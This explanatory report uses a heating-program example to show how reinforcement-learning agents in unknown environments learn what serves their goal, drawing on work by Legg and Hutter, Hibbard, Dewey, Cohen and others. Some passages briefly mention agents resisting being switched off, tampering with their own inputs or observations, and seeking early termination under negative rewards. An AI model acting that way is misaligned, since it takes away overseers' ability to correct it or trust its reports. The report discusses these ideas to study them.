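# Why agents in unknown environments must learn which actions serve their goal, and how that affects what they do

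## What are an agent, a goal and an unknown environment?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives inputs and selects outputs in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a chess engine and a program that steers a robot or trades shares. Some agents start with the rules of their environment and can compute what each output would lead to. Others lack those rules and must learn from their inputs which outputs serve the goal. The behavior of an agent that has to learn depends on the inputs it has received so far, its designers' initial assumptions and what it tries out. Much AI safety research consists of predictions about what capable agents would do, and those predictions differ between the two kinds of agent.

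### The loop of actions and percepts

Suppose a heating program runs on a small computer in a room with two unlabelled switches. In each round, the program sets each switch to on or off, so it has four possible *actions*. It then receives a *percept*, which consists of a thermometer reading in whole degrees and a 1 if the room is warm or a 0 if it is not. The program's goal is a warm room, and its designers built it to collect as many 1s as it can. A number that an agent receives as part of its percepts, and that its designers built it to maximise over time, is called a *reward*.

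This turn-taking is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) uses a similar illustration, in which "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0.

The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. Suppose the program turns on only the first switch and reads 15 degrees, then turns on only the second and reads 17. The history now contains two rounds and a little evidence that the second switch runs a heater. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. With four actions and, say, forty possible readings, there are 160 possible histories after one round and about 10²² after ten, even ignoring the points. That is too many to list in a table, so a policy has to be a procedure,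 such as "leave on whichever switch was turned on before the last rise in temperature".

The *environment* is whatever determines the next percept, given the history and the latest action. *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online introduction to the theory of such agents, treats the environment as a probability distribution over percepts and the policy as a probability distribution over actions. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions and percepts in every round gives the probability of any history. For the heating program, the environment includes the wiring, the heater, the walls, the weather and anyone who opens the window. If the program had the wiring diagram and the physics of the room, its environment would be *known*, as chess is to a chess engine. It has neither, so its environment is *unknown*, and it must work with *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how actions lead to percepts.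 One world-model is "the first switch runs the heater", and another is "the second switch runs it".

One reason to give an agent its goal through a reward signal is that the signal presupposes very little about the agent. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent with a good command of language. Designers could also build the goal in, but Legg and Hutter object that each agent would then have just one goal. With reward, the goal in a narrow sense is always to get as much reward as possible, while in a broad sense it is whatever causes reward to arrive. For the heating program, the narrow goal is points and the broad goal is a warm room, and the percepts are its only evidence about the broad goal. Reward is the simplest case of *goal-information*, meaning percepts that the agent treats as evidence about what serves its goal. A typed instruction would be another case.

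"As many points as it can" also leaves the time period unspecified. Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), compares an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has 90 points and the second has 36. The second takes the lead only after round 640. Which agent does better depends on the *planning horizon*, or how far into the future the agent counts results when it chooses. If the room takes three rounds to warm up, a heating program with a horizon of one round has no reason to turn on the heater. One common way to set the horizon is to multiply the value of a reward by some factor below 1 for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, the agent plans roughly 20 rounds ahead.

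### Which programs are agents?

Taken literally, the formalism counts almost anything as an agent. *Universal Intelligence* allows a policy to be an algorithm that prints the digits of a square root, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. The definition above excludes the digit-printing algorithm because it has no goal. It prints the same digits whatever input it receives, and none of its output is a means to an end.

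The thermostat is much harder to place, and researchers disagree about it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put it on a "knife edge" because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" describe it about equally simply. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rules it out because merely comparing two temperatures involves no appraisal of what matters in the situation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classes it as reactive, with no model beyond the physics implicit in its design.

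*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more useful test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician rewires the room so that the thermostat's "on" signal starts a cooler. The thermostat will keep signalling "on" as the room gets colder. The heating program, if it learns, will detect the falling temperature and change how it uses its switches. By this test the heating program is an agent and the thermostat, considered apart from the engineer who designed it, is not.

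The tests can give opposite answers for an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "cat". Once training ends and its weights stay fixed, it returns the same label for the same photograph whatever the label's consequences, so it fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. It is more likely to count as an agent under the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which compares two kinds of description. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal together with the actions that best serve it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then shifts the probability towards whichever better predicts the observed behaviour. In their test case, a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons, there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices but only four goals. Some trajectories fit a goal better and others fit a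 device. They also mention the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program, which can play at a high level just by reacting. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. A good classifier could likewise be described by its weights or, much more briefly, as aiming at the correct label.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent has no absolute answer. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs, and they argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal "set the temperature to 20". Their argument is philosophical, as they acknowledge,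 and has no formal proof. It is also much weaker where designers have written down a number for the program to maximise, because the designers have already chosen the boundary and the goal.

This report asks how an agent learns what serves its goal, so what matters about a program is whether its outputs affect its later inputs and whether it changes its outputs in response to the results. A classifier with fixed weights that labels a stack of photographs meets neither condition, so it is sensible not to count it as an agent. The same network could still be part of an agent, such as a program that chooses which photograph to request next and learns from its score.

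### What does "advanced" add?

The heating program is a very limited agent. An *advanced agent* selects actions for its goal at least as well as people do across a wide range of environments. Two well-known attempts to define this kind of idea precisely take nearly opposite approaches.

Legg and Hutter begin by defining intelligence in plain words, as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many kinds of environment. They turn this definition into a formula for the score Υ of a policy π:

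Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weighting reflects Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

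A specialist does badly on this measure. *Universal Intelligence* compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue would be far better at chess, but the learner gets the higher score because chess is one environment with a small weight, and the learner earns some reward in many simple ones.

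The formula gives "a wide range of environments" an exact meaning, but nobody can compute K, only approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which attempts this, describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure description length. A bigger problem for defining "advanced" is that people have no score, so the measure doesn't show where human level lies. *Universal Intelligence* says the human score is hard to know without experiments, and speculates that it may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in the human senses. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still reviews the measure among the candidate definitions.

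Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, lists separate abilities rather than using a single scale. Any of them might make a system powerful enough to need special safety measures or to affect the world on a large scale. Some are defined without reference to human ability, such as choosing actions by their expected consequences, or "big-picture strategic awareness", which means having a world-model that includes facts such as "I run on computing hardware". Others are relative to people, such as finding strategies that no human would think of. The page links these abilities to particular problems. For instance, an agent might resist being switched off if it has strategic awareness and can also plan across different domains. Planning across domains could let an agent study both beaver dams and beehives and then build a stronger dam with a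 honeycomb structure, which neither beavers nor bees can do.

The list is closer than the formula to what people worry about, but it is much looser. Arbital admits that "advanced" has no neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and defends the informality because what a program does matters more than what one calls it. That is a fair reply to quibbles about words, but it doesn't settle how much of an ability counts or how many abilities an agent needs. One reader objects in a comment that the page switches between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The objection seems right, because a prediction that holds for the first group may fail for the second.

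*General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a proof that an agent can handle a broad enough variety of simple tasks only if it has learned an accurate model of its environment, and that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate that environment. If so, an advanced agent cannot rely on reflexes alone.

### Why no program can model its whole environment

An accurate reading can still be incomplete. The heating program receives one number per round from one spot in the room, but the next reading also depends on the temperature near the window, the state of the boiler and the plans of the people next door, none of which the program observes. Aslanides describes the general case, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent gets only incomplete and noisy percepts of it.

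The environment is also bigger than the program, so better sensors would not remove the difficulty. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, like a pattern of cells computing inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. The environment always has more capacity than the agent it contains, however large the agent is. In this setting, an agent that stops learning is always suboptimal. That result concerns the paper's own objective, which rewards behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from past experience. It would not carry over to a heating program in a room that never changes.

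The environment also contains the program. A complete model of the room would have to include the computer in the corner, and therefore the model itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) states the problem this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

The loop of actions and percepts leaves all this out. It treats agent and environment as separate things joined by two channels, and Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game, sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Like Emmy, the heating program is part of the world it acts on. Its processor gives off heat, so a long calculation slightly warms the room, even though calculating is not one of the four actions. If the processor overheats,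 the program may crash without receiving any percept of it.

The embedded-agency objection is that theories built on the separation may fail fundamentally for agents like Emmy, rather than being slightly inaccurate. To choose between two actions, an agent has to work out what would follow from each. If it can model itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the second action, that action has probability zero, and the usual formula for its consequences divides zero by zero. Learning is also a problem, because much of the theory assumes that one of the agent's world-models is correct, and an agent smaller than its environment may have no correct world-model. Its predictions can still stay within a fixed loss of those of its best world-model, but the probabilities it gives to its world-models may oscillate forever.

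The assumption fails even for AIXI, an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and considers every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is not among those the first one considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and reports both positive and negative results.

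Demski and Garrabrant grant that we can learn something from the dualistic theory about realistic agents whose world-models are good enough, and they don't object that it is an idealisation nobody could run. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything that affects the inside of an embedded agent reaches it through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one facing a partly observed environment. Under that condition, separating the agent from its environment is harmless. A heating program on a cool and reliable computer comes close to meeting the condition, but one on a computer that people can open up and reprogram does not. In both cases the thermometer and its cable are part of the environment, so the program's actions can affect them even in the dualistic theory.

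## How can a goal be built into a program?

To give a program a goal, such as keeping a room warm, its designers have to supply a calculation that ranks one course of action above another. They usually use a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers can depend on the program's own outputs, the results of those outputs in an environment whose rules the program already has, the percepts it receives, or conditions in the world that it has to infer from percepts. Designers can also leave the utility function open and let the program collect evidence about it. These choices greatly affect how much the program has to learn.

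### Goals about the program's own outputs

"Print ones" is about as simple as a goal can be. The score is the number of ones in the output, so a program that prints only ones gets the highest possible score, and no percept could give it a reason to change. The equivalent for the heating program would be "keep the second switch on". The program could achieve that in a freezing room where the second switch runs a fan, because warmth isn't part of the goal. A program with such a goal barely counts as an agent, since it doesn't need its inputs.

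Daniel Dewey, who worked on how agents could learn what to value, gives a short proof that this pattern covers every agent. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each history in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to all other histories. A program that maximizes this utility will behave exactly as the policy does. Designers could give the heating program excellent behavior this way, but they would need an excellent policy before they could write the utility function, and they could simply run that policy instead.

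Even the goal "print ones" can depend on the environment. If it means putting ink on paper, the agent needs a printer, which is part of the environment. The program also has to keep running. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe an agent that picks 1 or 2 in every round and receives that number as its reward, with each round of delay halving what a reward is worth. Each time the agent picks 2, there is a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Without that risk, always picking 2 would be worth 2 and always picking 1 would be worth 1. With it, always picking 2 is worth only 2/3. The best outputs therefore depend on a fact about the environment, even though the rewards depend only on the agent's outputs. An agent with a goal about its own outputs can do without learning only if nothing outside can stop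 it.

### Goals about results in a known environment

A chess engine's goal is checkmate, which depends on the opponent's replies as well as the engine's own moves. But the engine has the rules, so it can work out which position any series of moves and replies leads to. It can then use its goal to score each move by the positions that could follow.

The general formula uses a₁…aₙ for a sequence of actions, e₁…eₙ for a sequence of percepts and U for the utility function:

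V(a₁…aₙ) = Σ P(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) · U(a₁e₁…aₙeₙ)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of percepts. P(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) is the probability that the environment produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions, calculated as the product of the probabilities for each round. So the value of a plan is the average utility of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If U depends only on the actions and nothing can end the interaction early, the probabilities add up to 1, so the formula reduces to the simple score for "print ones".

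Suppose the designers tell the heating program that its first switch runs a fan that draws in cold air and its second runs the heater. A round with only the heater on ends warm with probability 0.8, and a round with any other setting ends warm with probability 0.1. The goal is to get as many warm rounds as possible out of two. If the program runs only the heater in both rounds, it gets two warm rounds with probability 0.64 and one with probability 0.32, so the plan is worth 1.6 warm rounds on average. Running only the fan and then only the heater is worth 0.9. The program can rank all its plans this way before it receives any percepts.

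Chance makes fixed plans inadequate even when the program knows all the rules. Suppose now that the heater never fails, and that the sun shines either for both rounds or for neither, with equal probability. The sun or the heater alone makes the room warm, both together make it too hot, and neither leaves it too cold. Any fixed plan gives one warm round on average. The policy "turn the heater on, then turn it off if the room is too hot" gives an average of 1.5. In a known but random environment, the program therefore has to score policies. The formula stays the same, except that each action is now the one the policy prescribes given the percepts so far. The program learns from the first reading whether the sun is out, but it has already worked out what to do in either case.

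There are a great many policies to score. With four actions and forty possible readings, the heating program has 16 fixed plans for two rounds and about 5 × 10²⁴ policies. It doesn't have to list them, because it can work backwards from the end. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the calculation in this form:

v(h) = w · u(h) + max v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ P(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here h is a history, a is the next action, o is the percept that follows and w is the weight for delay. The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value over the percepts that may follow it. For two rounds, the program must evaluate only 25,600 complete histories.

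Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced AIXI, calls the problem of maximising utility "formally solved" once the environment's probabilities are known. It adds that designers usually know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. Even when they know both, a formal solution may be useless in practice. For chess or go, it requires a sum with far too many terms for any computer, so real programs approximate it.

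Michael Cohen, who studies how generally intelligent agents would behave, thinks this kind of approximation deserves its own name. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he says that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for go and chess, "get called reinforcement learning" but might better be called *optimal control*. They have the rules of the game and need only find a good way to represent the best policy. In fully general reinforcement learning, the agent also has to learn what its actions do. Cohen admits that AlphaGo isn't a clean example, because it has no rule for what a human opponent will play. It trains by playing against itself and treats the other player as known, though that player changes as training goes on.

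AlphaGo learns by changing its weights with experience, but with unlimited computing power it could have worked out perfect play from the rules alone. The heating program with unlabelled switches can't work out which switch runs the heater by calculation alone, however much computing power it has.

### Goals that are a known function of percepts

Without the wiring diagram, the program can still have the original goal of collecting as many 1s as possible. The designers can write this utility function in one line, and the program has nothing to learn about it. Yet the program can't compute the value of any plan, because the formula needs P, which nobody has supplied. Leaving the second switch on for both rounds is worth 1.6 if that switch runs the heater, but only 0.2 if the wiring is reversed. If the program gives each wiring a probability of one half, every plan that turns on one switch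 per round has an expected value of 0.9, so it has no reason to prefer either switch. Designers can therefore hard-code a goal as a function of percepts without hard-coding it as a function of actions.

Legg and Hutter chose reward because it assumes so little about the agent. It also makes testing convenient, since setting an agent a new task only requires defining a new environment. But they acknowledge that a "universe" contains no rewards for particular agents and that, strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the environment's state. In their view, the most accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state and gives out rewards. For simplicity, they include the goal system in the environment.

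In the heating program's case, the goal system might be a line of code that compares the reading with 20 degrees. Designers who use reward therefore still have to decide what "warm" means, but they build that decision into whatever produces the reward instead of into the agent. Hibbard makes a related objection to the idea that reward works where designers know nothing. He argues that knowing an environment provides accurate information about what an agent should be doing is already significant knowledge about that environment. The two positions are compatible, because designers who use reward assume little about the agent's abilities but a good deal about its surroundings.

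The function of percepts doesn't have to be a sum of points for each round. A heating program could instead aim for the longest unbroken run of warm rounds in its first hundred. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI so that it can maximise almost any utility function over whole histories, with or without rewards. One of their motives is AI safety, since an agent whose goal is a separate, adjustable part might be easier to direct than one built to collect reward.

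Wyeth and Hutter need one restriction, that the utility function be *continuous*. This means that in any infinite history, the gap between the best and worst utilities still possible after the first n rounds shrinks to zero as n grows, so the remote future matters less and less. Without this restriction, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a single reward the first time it takes a certain action, worth 1 − 1/t if it does so in round t. Acting in round 2 earns 0.5 and acting in round 100 earns 0.99. Acting one round later always earns more, but never acting earns nothing, so every policy can be improved on. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy always exists when the utility function is continuous.

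The designers also have to decide how to value a history that breaks off. Some of AIXI's world-models are programs that stop producing percepts after a while, and no algorithm can tell these from the rest. One interpretation treats the probability missing from AIXI's predictions as the agent's chance of dying, so the designers have to assign a utility to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a pessimistic rule that assumes the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, both approaches give the same answer, since the worst continuation is one with no further reward. If the heating program instead lost a point for every cold round, the two approaches would differ. Death would end the losses, and earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter cite found suicidal behavior in agents with negative rewards. The pessimistic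 rule removes this incentive to die because it assumes that the losses continue.

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. It greatly widens the choice of goals but doesn't reduce what the agent has to learn, because the agent still averages over every environment that might be producing its percepts. The analysis also doesn't help designers decide which utility function to write.

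### Can designers write a correct function over whole histories?

Cohen argues that programmers can't write a function that scores how well a goal has been met, at least for an agent acting in the real world. The function would take a complete history of the agent's actions and percepts. To write it, programmers would have to know what every such history implies about the state of the world and how good that state is, and then put all this into code. Suppose a heating program's history shows the second switch on for forty rounds while the thermometer reading climbs from 15 to 20. The room may be warm, or someone may have left a mug of tea next to the thermometer. The history is the same either way, so the function has to give both situations the same score.

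No function of the history can give a number that always matches the actual state of the room. A function can be correct only in the sense that its number is the best estimate one can make from the history. Such a function exists, but to write it, the designers would need a model of the environment, which they don't have. They would have to know how often people leave tea next to thermometers, along with everything else that affects the reading.

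The interviewer on Hear This Idea asks why one can't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replies that the program then has its actions, its observations and a string of text, and there is no clear way to turn these into a rule for choosing actions that does what the text asks. He has seen no convincing proposal for doing this, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. Language models do respond to goals stated in words, but they get this ability from training rather than from a handwritten definition of the goal.

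If engineers write a simulation of the room, the program can run it forward, look up the simulated temperature in every corner and score any plan without a real percept. Cohen's objection doesn't apply within the simulation, but the scores describe only the simulated room. If the engineers forgot the draught under the door, the plan with the best score may leave the real room cold. To score plans this way, the program also needs access to the simulator before it acts. Designers often put an agent inside a simulation and give it only percepts. They could then score any plan themselves, but the agent faces an unknown environment and has to learn.

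Narrow artificial worlds are a better counterexample, and Cohen accepts them. AlphaTensor, another DeepMind program, searches a mathematical space for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its designers can define the goal completely because they can check exactly whether a candidate works and how many steps it takes. The results may also be useful outside that space. Cohen replies that a person first had to notice that this problem was worth isolating. He thinks an AI advanced enough to be dangerous could identify such problems itself, so people with goals in the real world would have little reason to confine it to one of them. This forecast about what people will build doesn't change the fact that a correct function is available for some valuable tasks.

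Many environments are partly known, so the difference between known and unknown environments is one of degree. Suppose the engineers tell the heating program everything about the room except which switch is which. It can compute two values for every plan, one for each possible wiring, and a few readings will probably show which wiring is correct. The strength of Cohen's argument depends on how much the missing facts affect the goal. In an ordinary house, a rough function that is right about the usual histories will often be good enough. Such a function is much riskier for an advanced agent with an open-ended goal, because a powerful search through possible plans is more likely to find histories that the designers never considered.

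### Goals about hidden states

A utility function over percepts may fail to capture what the designers want, even if the agent learns perfectly how its actions lead to percepts. If they want the bed by the window to be warm but the thermometer hangs by the door, the agent could get the right reading while the bed stays cold. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen objects that even a utility function over the whole history "still only takes what the agent can see".

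Hibbard proposes a utility function that depends on the agent's world-model. The agent first uses its history h to find the most probable model, which is the model q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q). Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the history, and ρ(q) is the prior probability of q, which is higher for shorter programs. Call the winning model q₀. The agent then computes utility from q₀'s internal states:

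u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

The sum runs over every sequence z of internal states that the model could have gone through. For the heating program, the relevant state is whether the bed is warm, and the designers have set the utility at 1 for a warm bed and 0 for a cold one. If the model gives a warm bed a probability of 0.7, based on the readings by the door and the switch settings, the utility of the history is 0.7. The designers chose the utilities, but the agent has to learn how to estimate whether the bed is warm.

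One of Hibbard's examples shows how an agent can learn about something it never observes. The environment has three true-or-false variables, which usually step through a cycle of seven configurations. At each step, one variable has a 1% chance of being reversed. The agent observes two of the three variables and scores a point whenever one of its outputs matches the third. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, which isn't enough to keep track of a cycle of seven. The shortest model that fits the observations therefore contains a third variable that always equals the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier. With this model, the agent can work out the hidden value and score points.

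In Hibbard's design, the agent's utility function first rewards it for learning a model of its environment, then switches to the goal its designers care about after a training period. Hibbard admits that coincidences in the data could lead the agent to any of infinitely many wrong models, though he considers the right one overwhelmingly likely. He mainly wanted to design agents that would not prefer to feed themselves false observations, and he supports the claim that his agents would not do so with examples rather than a general proof.

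The difficult part is connecting the goal to the model, because the designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. They can't point to one of the model's variables, so they have to write a description and hope that it matches the right one. In the toy example the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which would fail if there were two such variables. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the goal in terms of a ready-made model. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a model-based goal at all. The physical world falls in between, since designers know it contains things such as people, businesses and crops, and can describe these with text, pictures or sounds.

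Hibbard's example of a realistic goal is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent would have to find matches in its model for both the name and "healthy". If it found no match, it would either fail or keep learning to try to find one. Hibbard expects human designers to know enough about the world to write descriptions that work, but he doesn't describe the matching procedure and assumes that someone will supply it. That is a large assumption because doctors disagree about what "healthy" means, even if a photograph and an address might well be enough to identify John Smith.

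A goal that matches an agent's model may also lose its clear meaning when the agent replaces that model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers this problem for goals that refer to the states or objects in a model. The agent can't plan until it resolves the problem, which De Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for dealing with these crises.

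Suppose the heating program's early model has a single number for the room's temperature, and its later, better model has separate numbers for the floor, ceiling, window and walls. "The room is warm" could now mean that the average temperature is high enough or that the coldest spot is, and these call for different settings if warm air collects under the ceiling. The old model gives no way to choose between the two meanings, because they were the same when the room had only one temperature.

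The crisis is more serious for some concepts than for others. If the program came to model the air as moving molecules, it could still work out the temperature from their average energy of motion, because physics relates the two descriptions. Other concepts may have no such link. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents smaller than their world need high-level models of things like tables and chairs, and that the objects people value may not appear in "better" models. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the possibility that any goal based on people's current understanding of the world, such as maximising "the meaningfulness of human life", may turn out to be undefined. Reward has an advantage here, because the heating program can still recognise a 1 among its percepts however much it revises its picture of the room.

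### Goals that the program is uncertain about

Designers may be unable to say which utility function they want, or may want the agent to work it out from what people do. In 2011 Dewey proposed agents for this purpose, now known as *value learners*. *Value Learning*, a page on the LessWrong website, quotes his central idea. The designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, together with a rule that gives each function a probability in light of the history. In the notation used above, the value of a plan becomes:

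V(a₁…aₙ) = Σ P(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) · Σ P(U | a₁e₁…aₙeₙ) · U(a₁e₁…aₙeₙ)

The outer sum runs over percepts, as before, and the inner sum runs over the utility functions in the pool. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities the utility functions would have if that future came about. Its example is a drone that brings a customer a sandwich and can fly to the customer's home or workplace. If the right destination depends on where the customer is, a message that the customer is at home should change what the drone tries to achieve.

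Suppose the heating program starts with equal probabilities for two goals, "keep the room at 17 degrees" and "keep it at 20". When the room reaches 20, the occupant opens a window. If the designers assume that a person who prefers 17 would do this with probability 0.8, and a person who prefers 20 with probability 0.2, the probability of the 17-degree goal rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The program receives no reward, but the open window is goal-information because the designers supplied a rule for treating it as evidence of the goal.

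Dewey's formula doesn't specify that rule, and writing it is the hard part. Part of Cohen's problem returns, because the designers have to say what every history implies about the goal. Their task is easier in one respect, since they can rely on a general assumption, such as that people usually act to get what they want, and let the agent work out the details. But if the occupant opened the window to let out a wasp, the program will draw the wrong conclusion unless the rule accounts for that possibility.

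*Assistance games* make the person a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a fixed parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both players know the prior probabilities of its possible values. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though it doesn't explicitly reward either.

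How much the robot should infer from an action depends on what the human would have done in other circumstances. If the occupant turns the heating down every time they leave the house, seeing them do it on their way out is no evidence that the room was too hot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the robot's beliefs depend on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it has just seen. If the designer gets that policy wrong, the robot will misread its evidence about θ.

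*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an informed human and an uninformed assistant who interact repeatedly, and gives efficient algorithms for both. It compares the reward they collect with a set fraction of what the best joint policy would have collected in hindsight. Under these algorithms, the human changes policy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. The guarantee applies to pairs that follow the algorithms, which real people may not do.

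An agent can know its environment and still be uncertain about its goal. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), two agents both know exactly how their joint actions change the state of the world, but one of them neither knows nor observes their shared reward function. In each episode, that agent commits to a policy and afterwards sees either its partner's full policy or just what happened. A heating program in this position would have the wiring diagram and the physics of the room, but would still have to watch the occupant to find out which temperature to aim for. Having a known environment isn't enough to turn such a program's goal into a function of its actions.

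Mathematically, an uncertain goal is close to a goal about hidden states. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces its game to a standard planning problem with a partly hidden state, in which θ is part of what the robot can't see. The practical difference is that the designers of Hibbard's agent have to describe a good state of the world, while the designers of the assistance robot have to describe how people behave when they want something.

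For the heating program, the five ways of specifying a goal compare as follows:

| What the goal depends on | Example | What the designers fix | What the agent must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own outputs | Keep the second switch on | A score for every sequence of outputs | Nothing, provided that nothing can stop it |
| Results in a known environment | Most warm rounds, with the wiring diagram supplied | The utility function and the environment's rules | No rules; percepts only show how chance events turned out |
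| A known function of percepts | Most 1s, with the wiring unknown | The function, and the device that produces the 1s | How its actions lead to percepts |
| Hidden states that it infers | A warm bed by the window, with the thermometer by the door | The utility function, and descriptions of the things it refers to | A world-model, the likely hidden states, and which parts of the model fit the descriptions |
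| A utility function that is itself uncertain | The temperature that the occupant prefers | The candidate functions, their prior probabilities, and a rule for what counts as evidence | Which candidate is right, and usually how the environment works |

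## Why can the right actions not be fixed in advance?

Designers who can't give a program the rules of its environment could still choose a list of actions in advance. The list would work well if the same actions succeeded in every environment the program might face, but it does badly when different environments require different actions.

### One program, two possible houses

Suppose the designers know that the heating program will run for ten rounds in one of two houses, which are equally likely. In the left-switch house, the left switch runs the heater and the right switch runs a fan that draws in cold air. In the right-switch house, the switches are reversed. The heater never fails in this version, so the program earns a point in every round when the heater is on and the fan is off, and in no other round.

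An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions ignores its percepts. If it turns on only the left switch in k rounds and only the right switch in the other 10 − k, it earns k points in the left-switch house and 10 − k in the right-switch house. The average is 5 for any k. Rounds with both switches on or both off earn nothing in either house, so they lower the average. Tossing a coin in every round doesn't raise the average, because it picks one of these sequences at random.

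Now suppose the program turns on only the left switch in the first round and checks the result. If the room is warm, it leaves the switches alone. If not, it uses only the right switch for the remaining nine rounds. It earns 10 points in the left-switch house and 9 in the right-switch house, an average of 9.5. No program can average more, because nothing distinguishes the houses before the first action. Any program therefore averages at most half a point in the first round, and it can earn at most nine points in the other nine.

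The designers can write this rule without knowing which house the program will run in. So they can fix the policy in advance, but not the actions. The same was true in the room that the sun sometimes warmed, where a policy did better than every fixed plan even though the program had all the rules.

The general argument does not depend on probabilities. If no single sequence of actions does well in both of two worlds, a program that ignores its percepts will do badly in at least one of them, because it acts the same way in both. To do well in both, a program must act differently in each. Since its actions depend only on its history, this is possible only if the two worlds give it different percepts and it responds to the difference.

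The gap between a fixed sequence of actions and a program that learns grows with the number of possibilities. If exactly one of m switches runs the heater, each with equal probability, the best fixed sequence earns an average of n/m points in n rounds. A program that tries the switches in turn and stays with the one that works loses an average of (m − 1)/2 rounds. With ten switches and a hundred rounds, the fixed sequence averages 10 points and the learning program averages 95.5.

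In other cases, learning adds little or nothing to the score. If the left-switch house has a probability of 0.99, always using the left switch earns an average of 9.9 points in ten rounds, and checking the result raises this only to 9.99. If there is only one round, the program can't use what it learns. If its percepts carry no information about the temperature, it can't average more than 5 points in ten rounds.

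### Learning that happens earlier

A program need not learn for itself if its designers have already found out which action works. An electrician could look behind the switches, find which one runs the heater and write a program that always uses it. That program earns 10 points, half a point more than the best learner can average, because the electrician has already done the learning. Evolution can play a similar role for animals. A newborn baby sucks when something touches the roof of its mouth, without first discovering that this brings milk.

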